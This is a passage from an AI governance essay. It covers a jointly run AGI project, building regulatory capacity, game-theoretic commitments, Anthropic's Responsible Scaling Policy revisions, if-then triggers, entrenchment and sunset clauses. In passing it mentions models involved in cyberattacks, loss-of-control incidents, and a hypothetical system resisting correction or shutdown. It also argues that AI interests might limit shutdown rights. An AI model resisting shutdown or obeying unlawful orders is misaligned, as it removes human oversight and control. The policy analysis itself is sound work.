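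Five years after AGI, the United States might see little reason to give up its majority. The draft does not specify what would happen if the members failed to agree. The Netherlands and Japan have leverage now because the US needs their chipmaking equipment, so they might get better permanent terms by negotiating before AGI. However, everyone would know less at that point about what the terms should cover.

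Countries outside the founding group would have much less say. Forethought acknowledges that its voting shares underrepresent most of the world's population, but thinks this may be the best arrangement the US would accept. It also calls its specific proposals "almost certainly off-base" and has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because it now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve the alignment problem. If they do, the ability to stop every project at once is less valuable, so the risk of someone seizing a single centralised project becomes a stronger reason not to create one.

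Governments could test some of these protections before the project built anything powerful. For example, they could run drills to see whether staff can halt a training run when their leaders want to continue, and whether Japan can use its kill switch without American consent. These drills could not show whether the strongest member would still respect those powers after AGI gave it a decisive advantage, so the other members would need safeguards that work without its cooperation.

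## Preparing governments to regulate later

A government can also prepare to control advanced AI without running its own project or yet restricting anyone else's. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI advise democratic governments to avoid heavy rules for now while they gather information, hire experts and pass laws that officials can update quickly. These preparations would let governments regulate AI well if strict regulation proves necessary.

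They admit that keeping options open is a moderate idea, but the amount they think governments should spend on it is radical: "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital." This spending would serve the same purpose as the extra machines Epstein's firm buys before it knows the price of its product.

### Four assumptions

The argument has four assumptions, and each supports a different part of the advice. "Transformative AI" here means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

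| Assumption | What depends on it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI may well arrive within ten years | Spending almost without limit | An ordinary agency budget would do |
| Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it | Holding back detailed rules | Governments could write the right rules today |
| Some government oversight is inevitable, because the technology will matter to national security | Building public capacity instead of relying on the market | Governments might never need the capacity |
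| Building the capacity takes years | Starting now | Governments could wait for clearer evidence |

People can therefore accept part of the strategy. Someone who expects transformative AI in 30 years could still favour better testing, but would have no reason to prioritise it over almost everything else.

The argument also assumes that the measures barely slow innovation, which Winter and Bullock defend at length, and that a prepared government will act when it should. Neither claim is on their list of assumptions. The fourth assumption on the list covers the time it takes to build an agency, but not the time it takes to pass a law.

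Winter and Bullock overstate the case for unlimited spending. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste of money, a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would justify the cost a thousand times over. That would be true only if the measure brought benefits worth 20,000 times its cost whenever it worked, which is $6 trillion for a programme costing $300 million. Preventing a catastrophe might be worth that much, but a slightly better report on a model's abilities probably wouldn't be. The case for generous spending is still strong, because the programme would need to be worth only $6 billion when it worked to break even. Political capital is much scarcer than money, though, and a government that uses it on one bill may not have enough left for another.

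### What a government would need

Governments can make companies publish information or report it privately to an agency. Academics and campaigners can check published information, while private reports can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Winter and Bullock want both. They think private reporting would cost companies very little, and cite a rule that the Biden administration proposed. The rule would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months with safety test results and details of how they protected their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

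Independent auditors could then check whether a company's safety policy is good enough and whether the company follows it. Employees may also know about dangers that their employer hasn't reported. Ordinary whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal. California's AI transparency law, SB 53, goes further, but only for staff whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who tell the right agency about a substantial and specific danger, much as US law protects railway workers who report hazards.

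Governments need experts to use this information. Winter and Bullock advise governments to hire more experts than current rules require, and to keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. Testing models now would also give staff practice before the results become urgent.

Better security would stop foreign states from undermining a government's decision to delay a dangerous model. Persuading or ordering a company to wait achieves much less if another country has already stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed voluntary security standards and make them a condition of federal contracts, as the Pentagon already does for its suppliers' cybersecurity.

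Officials also need legal authority that does not go out of date. A legislature could pass rules that take effect only after a specified event, or require companies to control a risk while letting them choose how. It could also let an agency decide which models a law covers.

### The definition in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 shows the risk of a legislature setting the definition itself. The bill, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Winter and Bullock describe as state of the art. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock argue that the release would have made the threshold more or less obsolete within months, and that legislators would have needed a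 new bill to change it.

"Obsolete" is somewhat too strong. The $6 million figure excludes earlier experiments and the later training that turned the base model into R1. The leading American developers were still spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, so the law would have covered them. But the law would have missed a cheap model with similar abilities, and no regulator could have lowered the threshold to include it.

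Earlier versions of the bill had a definition that was easier to update. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the rigid cost threshold to assure startups that the law would affect only very large businesses. When a regulator can change a rule later, companies are less certain about what the law will require of them.

A newer bill partly repeats the mistake. The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require officials to review this threshold at least every two years and to set it at the level that best captures dangerous models, but it would only allow them to raise it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If developers learned to build a dangerous model with less computation, officials could not lower the threshold to cover it until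 Congress changed the law.

### What existed by December 2026

So far the United States has followed the advice to hold back but has done little of the preparation. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that it still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December. California and New York have passed laws that make developers publish their safety policies. In June President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

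The federal centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards has since changed its name, and it is struggling. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research. More money would help it hire people but could not protect them from this kind of interference.

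Congress may strengthen the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to give it a permanent basis in law. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, says that Republicans hope to pass legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The legislation would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. Security standards for models are also still only a proposal. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a bill from October that would have a federal agency write voluntary standards.

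The European Union has done more to collect information. The code of practice under its AI Act calls for developers to write detailed safety plans and a report on each model, and some of these documents go to a regulator, the European AI Office. From August 2026, EU law was also due to protect people who report breaches of the Act, though it generally does not protect someone who reports a danger that involves no breach of EU law. But the EU has struggled to hire experts, and most leading developers are American. The United Kingdom is strongest on expertise. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, and two successive governments have judged it partly by how many researchers it recruits from leading AI companies.

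### Objections to giving governments more capacity

Officials who acquire new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept this risk but reply that most of their measures, such as testing and hiring, give officials knowledge instead of power over companies. They expect elected politicians to supervise the rest.

Flexible rules can also weaken democracy, because an agency that changes a rule quickly may skip public consultation, and its staff answer to voters less directly than legislators do. Winter and Bullock agree that governments have to balance flexibility against democratic accountability, but they argue that an unprepared government is more likely to do something very undemocratic in a crisis, such as taking over AI development in a secret national project.

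A government could use its capacity against its own citizens. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War seemed to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

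Some people would rely mainly on private governance. Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, have proposed private regulators to supervise AI companies. Winter and Bullock like the idea, but point out that both proposals need a competent public office to oversee the regulators. Companies can also write good safety standards together, but they can't force a competitor to follow them.

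These replies are convincing for testing and reporting, but without emergency powers, officials might discover that a model is extremely dangerous and have no clear authority to stop its release until the legislature acts. Winter and Bullock argue against blocking state AI laws before federal ones exist, noting that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. That figure is also a reason to doubt that Congress would act in time on a warning from its own experts.

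### Who decides that the time has come

In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. One reader replied that reaching agreement would be harder than building the capacity to regulate. Several bills now before Congress propose different thresholds.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The term means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could challenge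 the order in court. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed verifiers, who would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the secretary.

The AI Kill Switch Act would instead let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A third bill would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by working slowly.

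The bills also have to specify how much evidence is enough to justify intervention. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, observes that the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on very large events. Developers would have to report a loss of control or a theft of weights even if nobody was harmed, but the secretary could suspend a model only if catastrophe was imminent. A series of smaller incidents might show that safeguards were failing across the industry without justifying an order against any particular model. Congress could add a milder power, such as the power to require outside testing after any loss of control.

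Whoever decides will also need honest advice. Staff at the US testing centre now report informally to a White House office, and critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, and the public would then learn less from the centre's experts even as the president heard more from them.

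The government can sometimes act without a new AI law, as it did with its order against Fable 5. Winter and Bullock warn that unprepared governments will regulate clumsily. This order was clumsy, because it ended up cutting off every user, but it was quick.

### Whether anyone would use the option

A company that dislikes regulation has good reason to support building regulatory capacity if it expects the government never to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed a larger role for the federal testing centre. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a June plan in which OpenAI also asked for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. Bullock argues that companies would benefit from capable regulators because, if the public suddenly demanded action, companies would prefer competent, targeted rules to crude ones. A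 better test of a company's motives than its support for capacity is whether it also supports giving somebody the power to stop its models.

Even the light measures have powerful opponents. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). This weakens Winter and Bullock's claim that their measures are politically realistic.

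They also wrote in April that much stricter policies, such as a moratorium on building data centres, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. In November US voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Those measures fall well short of a national moratorium, but they show that public opinion can move quickly. Democrats also won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build new models.

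Some politicians want binding rules first. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Developers would then have to wait until the government was ready to regulate them. But if Congress could not agree on the agency, the pause would continue by default.

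Winter and Bullock object that governments are bad at predicting technology. They cite a 1992 US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete, and add that a regulatory system is hard to change once it exists. By contrast, writers such as Adam Thierer want governments to enforce existing law and leave the rest to voluntary standards, and Rinehart argues that regulators already have enough authority that they can wait. Winter and Bullock reply that nobody would leave nuclear weapons to the market, and that AI may come to have comparable military importance.

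A hypothetical example shows where these camps differ. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will turn out to need strict rules. If it does, rules written now would prevent 60 units of harm, and better-informed rules written later would prevent 90. If it doesn't, rules written now would still cause 10 units of harm through lost innovation. The expected value of acting now is 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 10 = 11. The expected value of building capacity first is 0.3 × 90 = 27, leaving aside the budget, if the government is certain to act when it should. If it might not, building capacity first is better only if the chance that it will act is above about 41%. If the government could also use its capacity to upgrade the early rules, that threshold would rise to about 61%.

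Someone who puts the chance of needing strict rules at 2% would reject both acting now and building capacity. Acting now would be worth −8.6 units, and building capacity would be worth at most 1.8, so even a small risk of abuse could make building it a bad idea. Winter and Bullock agree with those who want rules now that AI will probably need regulation, so their disagreement is more about politics. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had been involved in cyberattacks, and the president responded in September by asking the industry to police itself. That is some evidence that officials are unlikely to act, though the Fable 5 order suggests the opposite. A legislature could make action more likely by deciding in advance which findings would oblige officials to act.

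## Binding commitments and the freedom to revise them

A legislature that decides in advance what officials must do gives up some freedom to choose later, but it may make other people more willing to cooperate. They act on what they expect a decision-maker to do, and may refuse to cooperate with someone who is free to let them down. If nobody else were involved, giving up that freedom would be a loss, as the rule of keeping options open implies, because someone acting alone can decline to use an option.

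### Why giving up an option can pay

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how giving up the freedom to break a promise can help the person making it. In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to stay silent, but once free he would have no reason to keep the promise. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to a disgraceful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. Similarly, a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money, because lenders could not enforce its promise to repay.

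*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a related problem for governments that want only what is best for the public. In one example, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. Suppose the public loses 10 units if people build there and the government protects them with levees, and 30 units if people build without levees. The government announces that it will never build levees. But levees are the better choice once the houses exist, so people expect the government to build them and go ahead with their houses. If the law made levees impossible, nobody would build houses and the public would lose nothing. The freedom to build levees is therefore worth 20 units once the houses exist, but −10 units beforehand, because it leads people to build.

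A regulator could face the same problem with AI. It might warn that it will withdraw any unsafe model, however many hospitals use it. If the hospitals expect the regulator to relent, they have little reason to keep a substitute ready, and if they don't have one, the regulator has a good reason to relent.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that people can easily see when a government departs from them. They also recommended procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, a legislature could require a two-year delay before changes to economic policy take effect.

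Commitment also matters inside an organisation. *Optionality, commitment and preparation*, an Unpredictable Patterns newsletter essay about technology companies, argues that leaders who keep every option open teach their staff not to commit to anything. It says that employees who work hard on a plan and then see it abandoned will hesitate the next time. The essay recommends committing to a few goals and preparing for the possibility that they are wrong.

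### Two developers who would both rather slow down

In an invented game, two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down for safety. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both would prefer getting 10 to getting 4. But whatever B does, A gets more by racing, and the same is true for B. If they promise each other to slow down but can break the promise without penalty, both will race.

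Now suppose that a developer has to pay a fine of 6 if it races while the other slows down. Breaking the promise then brings 6 instead of 12, so each developer prefers to slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. With a fine of *F*, this threshold is 4/(2 + *F*), so a fine of 18 lowers it to 20%, and a fine of 2 or less is never enough. A's promise is useful only if B's is also binding, because if only A faces a fine, B will race and A should then race too.

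Both developers might want an exception that applies if a third developer refuses to join them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a refusal, in which case each of the two would lose 5 units by slowing down but still gain 4 by racing. Suppose also that the fine for breaking a binding promise is large enough that neither ever breaks one.

| Promise to slow down | Expected value to each |
|---|---|
| Not binding | 4 |
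| Binding without exceptions | 8.5 |
| Binding unless an outside judge finds that a third developer is racing | 9.4 |
| Binding unless the developer itself decides that a third developer is racing | 4 |

The best promise has an escape clause that releases the developers if an outside judge finds that a third developer is racing. If a developer can release itself, it will always gain by claiming that a third developer is racing, so its promise is one of the worst, worth no more than a promise without a fine. Even with an imperfect judge, the clause improves on a promise without exceptions as long as the judge wrongly releases the developers less than about 17% of the time when nobody else is racing.

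The game leaves out reputation. A developer that used the clause dishonestly might lose customers or staff, which would work like a fine, though perhaps not one large enough to deter dishonesty.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to adopt a policy of this kind, in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards that the company had to have in place once its models became capable enough. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety work fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, likewise describes a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public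 commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's promise always had gaps. The first version of its policy left the higher levels to be written later because they concerned systems nobody had built, an approach Anthropic compared to "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic could also revise the policy, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

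Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the general commitment to pause with promises that depend on what competitors do. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which currently means models that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
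| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Careless competitors are close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the race that people worry about most. Anthropic can still pause in that situation, and later versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* state this explicitly. Version 3.4, from July 2026, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the promises do not cover.

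Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it expected to need were more than any single company could put in place. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

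The two-developer game supports part of this reasoning. A developer that slows down alone gets 0, and if its promise doesn't change what its rivals do, it gives up its option and gains nothing. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has the right form, because Anthropic slows down if they do. But Anthropic decides for itself whether its competitors are careful and whether its lead is significant, and it pays no fine if it judges these in its own favor.

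### Does a promise bind if its maker can change it?

Critics see version 3.0 as proof that the policy never bound anyone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter post by Mowshowitz, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One is that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk.

Anthropic's own record of changes gives the critics more evidence. The company revised the policy eight times in less than three years. In 2023 it promised to write the safeguards for the fourth level before it reached the third, but in March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define tests for each new level in advance. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level's safeguards, it narrowed the range of insiders those safeguards had to stop from stealing a model.

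Other revisions fixed mistakes. The first version required tests every three months. Anthropic disclosed that it had once finished a round three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months because rushed tests were worse. The first version also required a safety margin that the company's methods could not reliably measure. If nobody had been able to change the policy, Anthropic would have had to keep promising something it could not check. Some revisions reduced the company's freedom. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to look after Anthropic's public mission, has been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

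However, the trust can't block changes to the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A commitment that a company is free to revise can still affect what it does. Anthropic says that its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Even goals that Anthropic calls non-binding may have some effect. One was to become, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records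 that it met this goal in October 2026. But Anthropic chose the goal, thought it achievable and judged the result, so this is weak evidence about what the company would do if keeping a promise meant falling behind a rival.

That pressure has probably grown since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, because shareholders can now press for faster profits. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that the company ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion, and that Amodei pledged that day to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe.

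A public listing could also make promises more binding. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, proposes rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that requires managers to assess their company's financial controls and many public companies to have an auditor check them. Under similar rules for AI, auditors would examine a company's most important safety controls. The company could still change its policy, but it would find it harder to ignore a policy that was still in force.

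California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety policies and comply with them, and a violation can be fined up to $1 million. But developers can rewrite these policies if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, and the maximum fine is tiny compared with what a leading company could gain by staying ahead.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

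The accord has one advantage over a single company's policy because several rivals made similar promises at the same time, so each has some reason to think the others will also accept the burden. Anthropic's promises about competitors have no outside judge, and the auditors could fill that role. But no signatory faces a legal penalty for breaking its word, so the accord resembles a version of the game in which developers exchange promises without a fine. Developers outside the accord, including those in China, promised nothing.

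Calvin's list of complaints includes Anthropic's comment, made after the accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". If a company believes this, it and its rivals will find it hard to trust each other's promises. The accord would be more convincing if the companies put the same duties into contracts or supported a law that imposed them on everybody. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has since called for legislation that would let regulators block releases, and even internal training, when the risk is unacceptable. In Schelling's terms, he is asking for the right to be sued, provided that his competitors get it too. Calvin objects that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress seemed to set a very high bar for the government to block a company's systems.

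### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that takes effect only when a stated trigger is met. A developer might promise to stop training a model if tests show that it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. This falls between stopping now and deciding later, because the developer keeps the option of continuing unless the danger appears. The developer also makes the promise before knowing how much money the dangerous model would bring in.

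A developer that wants to escape such a promise can dispute whether the trigger has been met. The trigger is hard to evade only if it can be measured by a method agreed on beforehand, outsiders judge whether it has been met, and ignoring it has serious consequences for the developer. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how difficult these conditions are to meet.

One of the triggers in version 3.0 concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In February Anthropic defined this as a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April it explained that "progress" meant gains in AI's overall abilities, not in researchers' productivity. In July it revised the definition so that the trigger would not be met if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

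Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty. METR later estimated a factor of about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

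On 10 November Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Using expectations has a clear advantage, because by the time a trend in test results proves that research has sped up, the research has already happened. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and even the evidence about the past was mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster, a reasonable concern that also suits Anthropic's interests.

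Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met when it could have kept arguing. Admitting this may have been easier because the trigger doesn't require a pause. The company plans to do ambitious research on security, keep full records of its AI development, test its models' goals more systematically and publish reports for outside review. If it had promised to stop training, it would have had a much stronger reason to dispute the last 0.03.

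A better trigger would specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. In such cases the company applied the stricter safeguards. A rule could require this by making the duties apply unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold.

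Regulators could also use two triggers. An early one, based on forecasts or rough tests, would impose light duties such as more frequent outside testing. A later one, based on firmer evidence, would impose heavy duties such as a halt. A false alarm at the early stage would do little harm, and the outside testers would already be in place to judge whether the later trigger had been met. To make the later trigger costly to ignore, developers could deposit a large sum with a third party and lose it if they continued after the testers told them to stop.

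### Making some protections hard to repeal

An if-then rule is little use if a new government can repeal it just before it takes effect. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary one, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote or separate votes before and after an election.

Limits on seizing power are strong candidates for binding commitments. A constitution might forbid military or police AI systems that would obey one leader in breaking the law. The people most likely to repeal this limit would be those who stood to gain from the repeal, and once they controlled an army of loyal AI systems, nobody could force them to restore it. Another candidate is a rule that people must remain able to correct, retrain or switch off advanced AI systems. A company or government might drop this rule to get more work out of a system, then be unable to reinstate it if the system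 resisted. In both cases, repealing the rule could be much harder to reverse than keeping it.

The philosopher Jon Elster compared this kind of self-restraint to that of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster treated constitutions as one way for a society to protect itself from its own later weakness. He was much more doubtful in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) because, unlike Ulysses, the people who write a constitution mostly bind others, including political opponents and people not yet born. A majority that expects to lose the next election may entrench its favourite policies simply to keep the winners from changing them.

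Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, gave the best-known defence of entrenchment in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He argued that constitutional rules can enable people as well as restrict them, much as the rules of grammar allow people to communicate. Voters can't choose a government without election rules, and if every generation had to settle those rules again, it would have little time to decide anything else. Restrictions that protect free debate and fair elections also help later majorities find and correct their mistakes.

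Holmes's argument is strongest for rules that keep later choices open. It gives much less support to entrenching a particular policy, and US constitutional history shows what can go wrong. The Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. In March 1861 Congress approved another amendment that would have stopped later amendments from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Several states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. Its supporters hoped to prevent a war, but it would have made slavery even harder to end.

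How sure legislators need to be before entrenching a protection depends on the harm from losing a good one and the harm from being stuck with a bad one. Suppose that repealing a good protection would do 100 units of harm, and that a later government has a 20% chance of repealing it if it is an ordinary law but only a 2% chance if it is entrenched. If the protection turns out to be a mistake, voters will correct an ordinary law but have a 60% chance of being stuck with an entrenched one. Legislators who are 95% sure that the protection is right should entrench it unless being stuck with a mistake would do more than 570 units of harm. If they are only 60% sure, that threshold falls to 45 units.

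By this reasoning, a ban on using AI to overthrow an elected government is a good candidate for entrenchment, since it is hard to imagine it leaving later voters much worse off. The power to shut down AI systems is a harder case. If some future systems have experiences and interests that deserve protection, an unlimited right to switch them off or rewrite their goals could look as bad to later generations as the slavery clauses do today. A legislature could reduce this danger by entrenching the requirement that shutdown remain possible, while leaving the rules on when anyone may use it to ordinary law.

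Entrenchment also needs people to enforce it. A two-thirds rule alone will not stop a leader who is prepared to overthrow the government, so courts, soldiers and the engineers who maintain the systems need to be able to refuse that leader's orders.

### What to bind and what to leave open

A reasonable rule of thumb is to make protections binding if they keep later choices possible and someone will be tempted to abandon them when they are needed most. Measurements and methods that depend on facts people are still learning should stay open to revision. For example, a law might make it hard to remove an outside body's power to stop a dangerous training run, but let that body update its tests every few months.

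Sometimes it is better to commit to a fixed measure, even a crude one. Two rivals that don't trust each other may need a number that both can check, such as a limit on computing power, even though it will miss some dangerous models. If either rival could change the number on its own, it would do so in its own favour.

A developer should also be wary of binding itself alone when the commitment is burdensome and its rivals are unlikely to follow. It can instead promise to slow down if they slow down too, with an outsider judging whether they have. It should still adopt safeguards that impose little burden. Anthropic put its third-level protections in place by itself at what it called reasonable cost, and a company can promise to keep protections like these whatever its competitors do.

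Even a well-chosen commitment may need an exception for emergencies. For instance, a developer might have to restart a halted system to stop a cyberattack. Whoever decides that the emergency is real should not profit from the exception.

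## Expiry dates and review clauses in AI law

Legislators who are unsure about a rule can add a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause is weaker because it only requires someone to examine the law by a set date, and the law stays in force whatever they find.

### What an expiry date changes

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) points out that the only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one is what happens if the legislature does nothing. Opponents of a permanent law have to pass a repeal to end it, whereas a temporary law ends unless its supporters pass a renewal. Passing legislation is hard, so whichever side has to act is at a disadvantage.

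In 1789, members of the first US Congress debated whether a tariff law should expire. Some thought an expiry date was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal. Congress adopted the expiry date, although this also allowed the president or a single house to block a renewal.

Whether a permanent or a temporary law is better depends on whether keeping a bad law or losing a good one would do more harm. Suppose legislators are 60% sure that a law is right, and a later legislature will fail half the time to repeal a bad permanent law or renew a good temporary one. If keeping a bad law would do 60 units of harm and losing a good one would do 10, the expected loss is 12 units for a permanent law (0.5 × 0.4 × 60) and 3 for a temporary one (0.5 × 0.6 × 10). If the two harms are swapped, the expected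 loss is 2 units for the permanent law and 18 for the temporary one. If the legislature fails to act more often, both losses grow, but the larger one stays larger as long as it neglects renewals and repeals equally often.

Gersen thinks temporary laws are most useful when the first decision is likely to be wrong. Legislators have to vote again with more information, and some of the fear that follows a shock has time to fade. However, he warns that they may examine a bill less carefully because it is temporary. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that her case is compelling for tax law but that she applies it too broadly.

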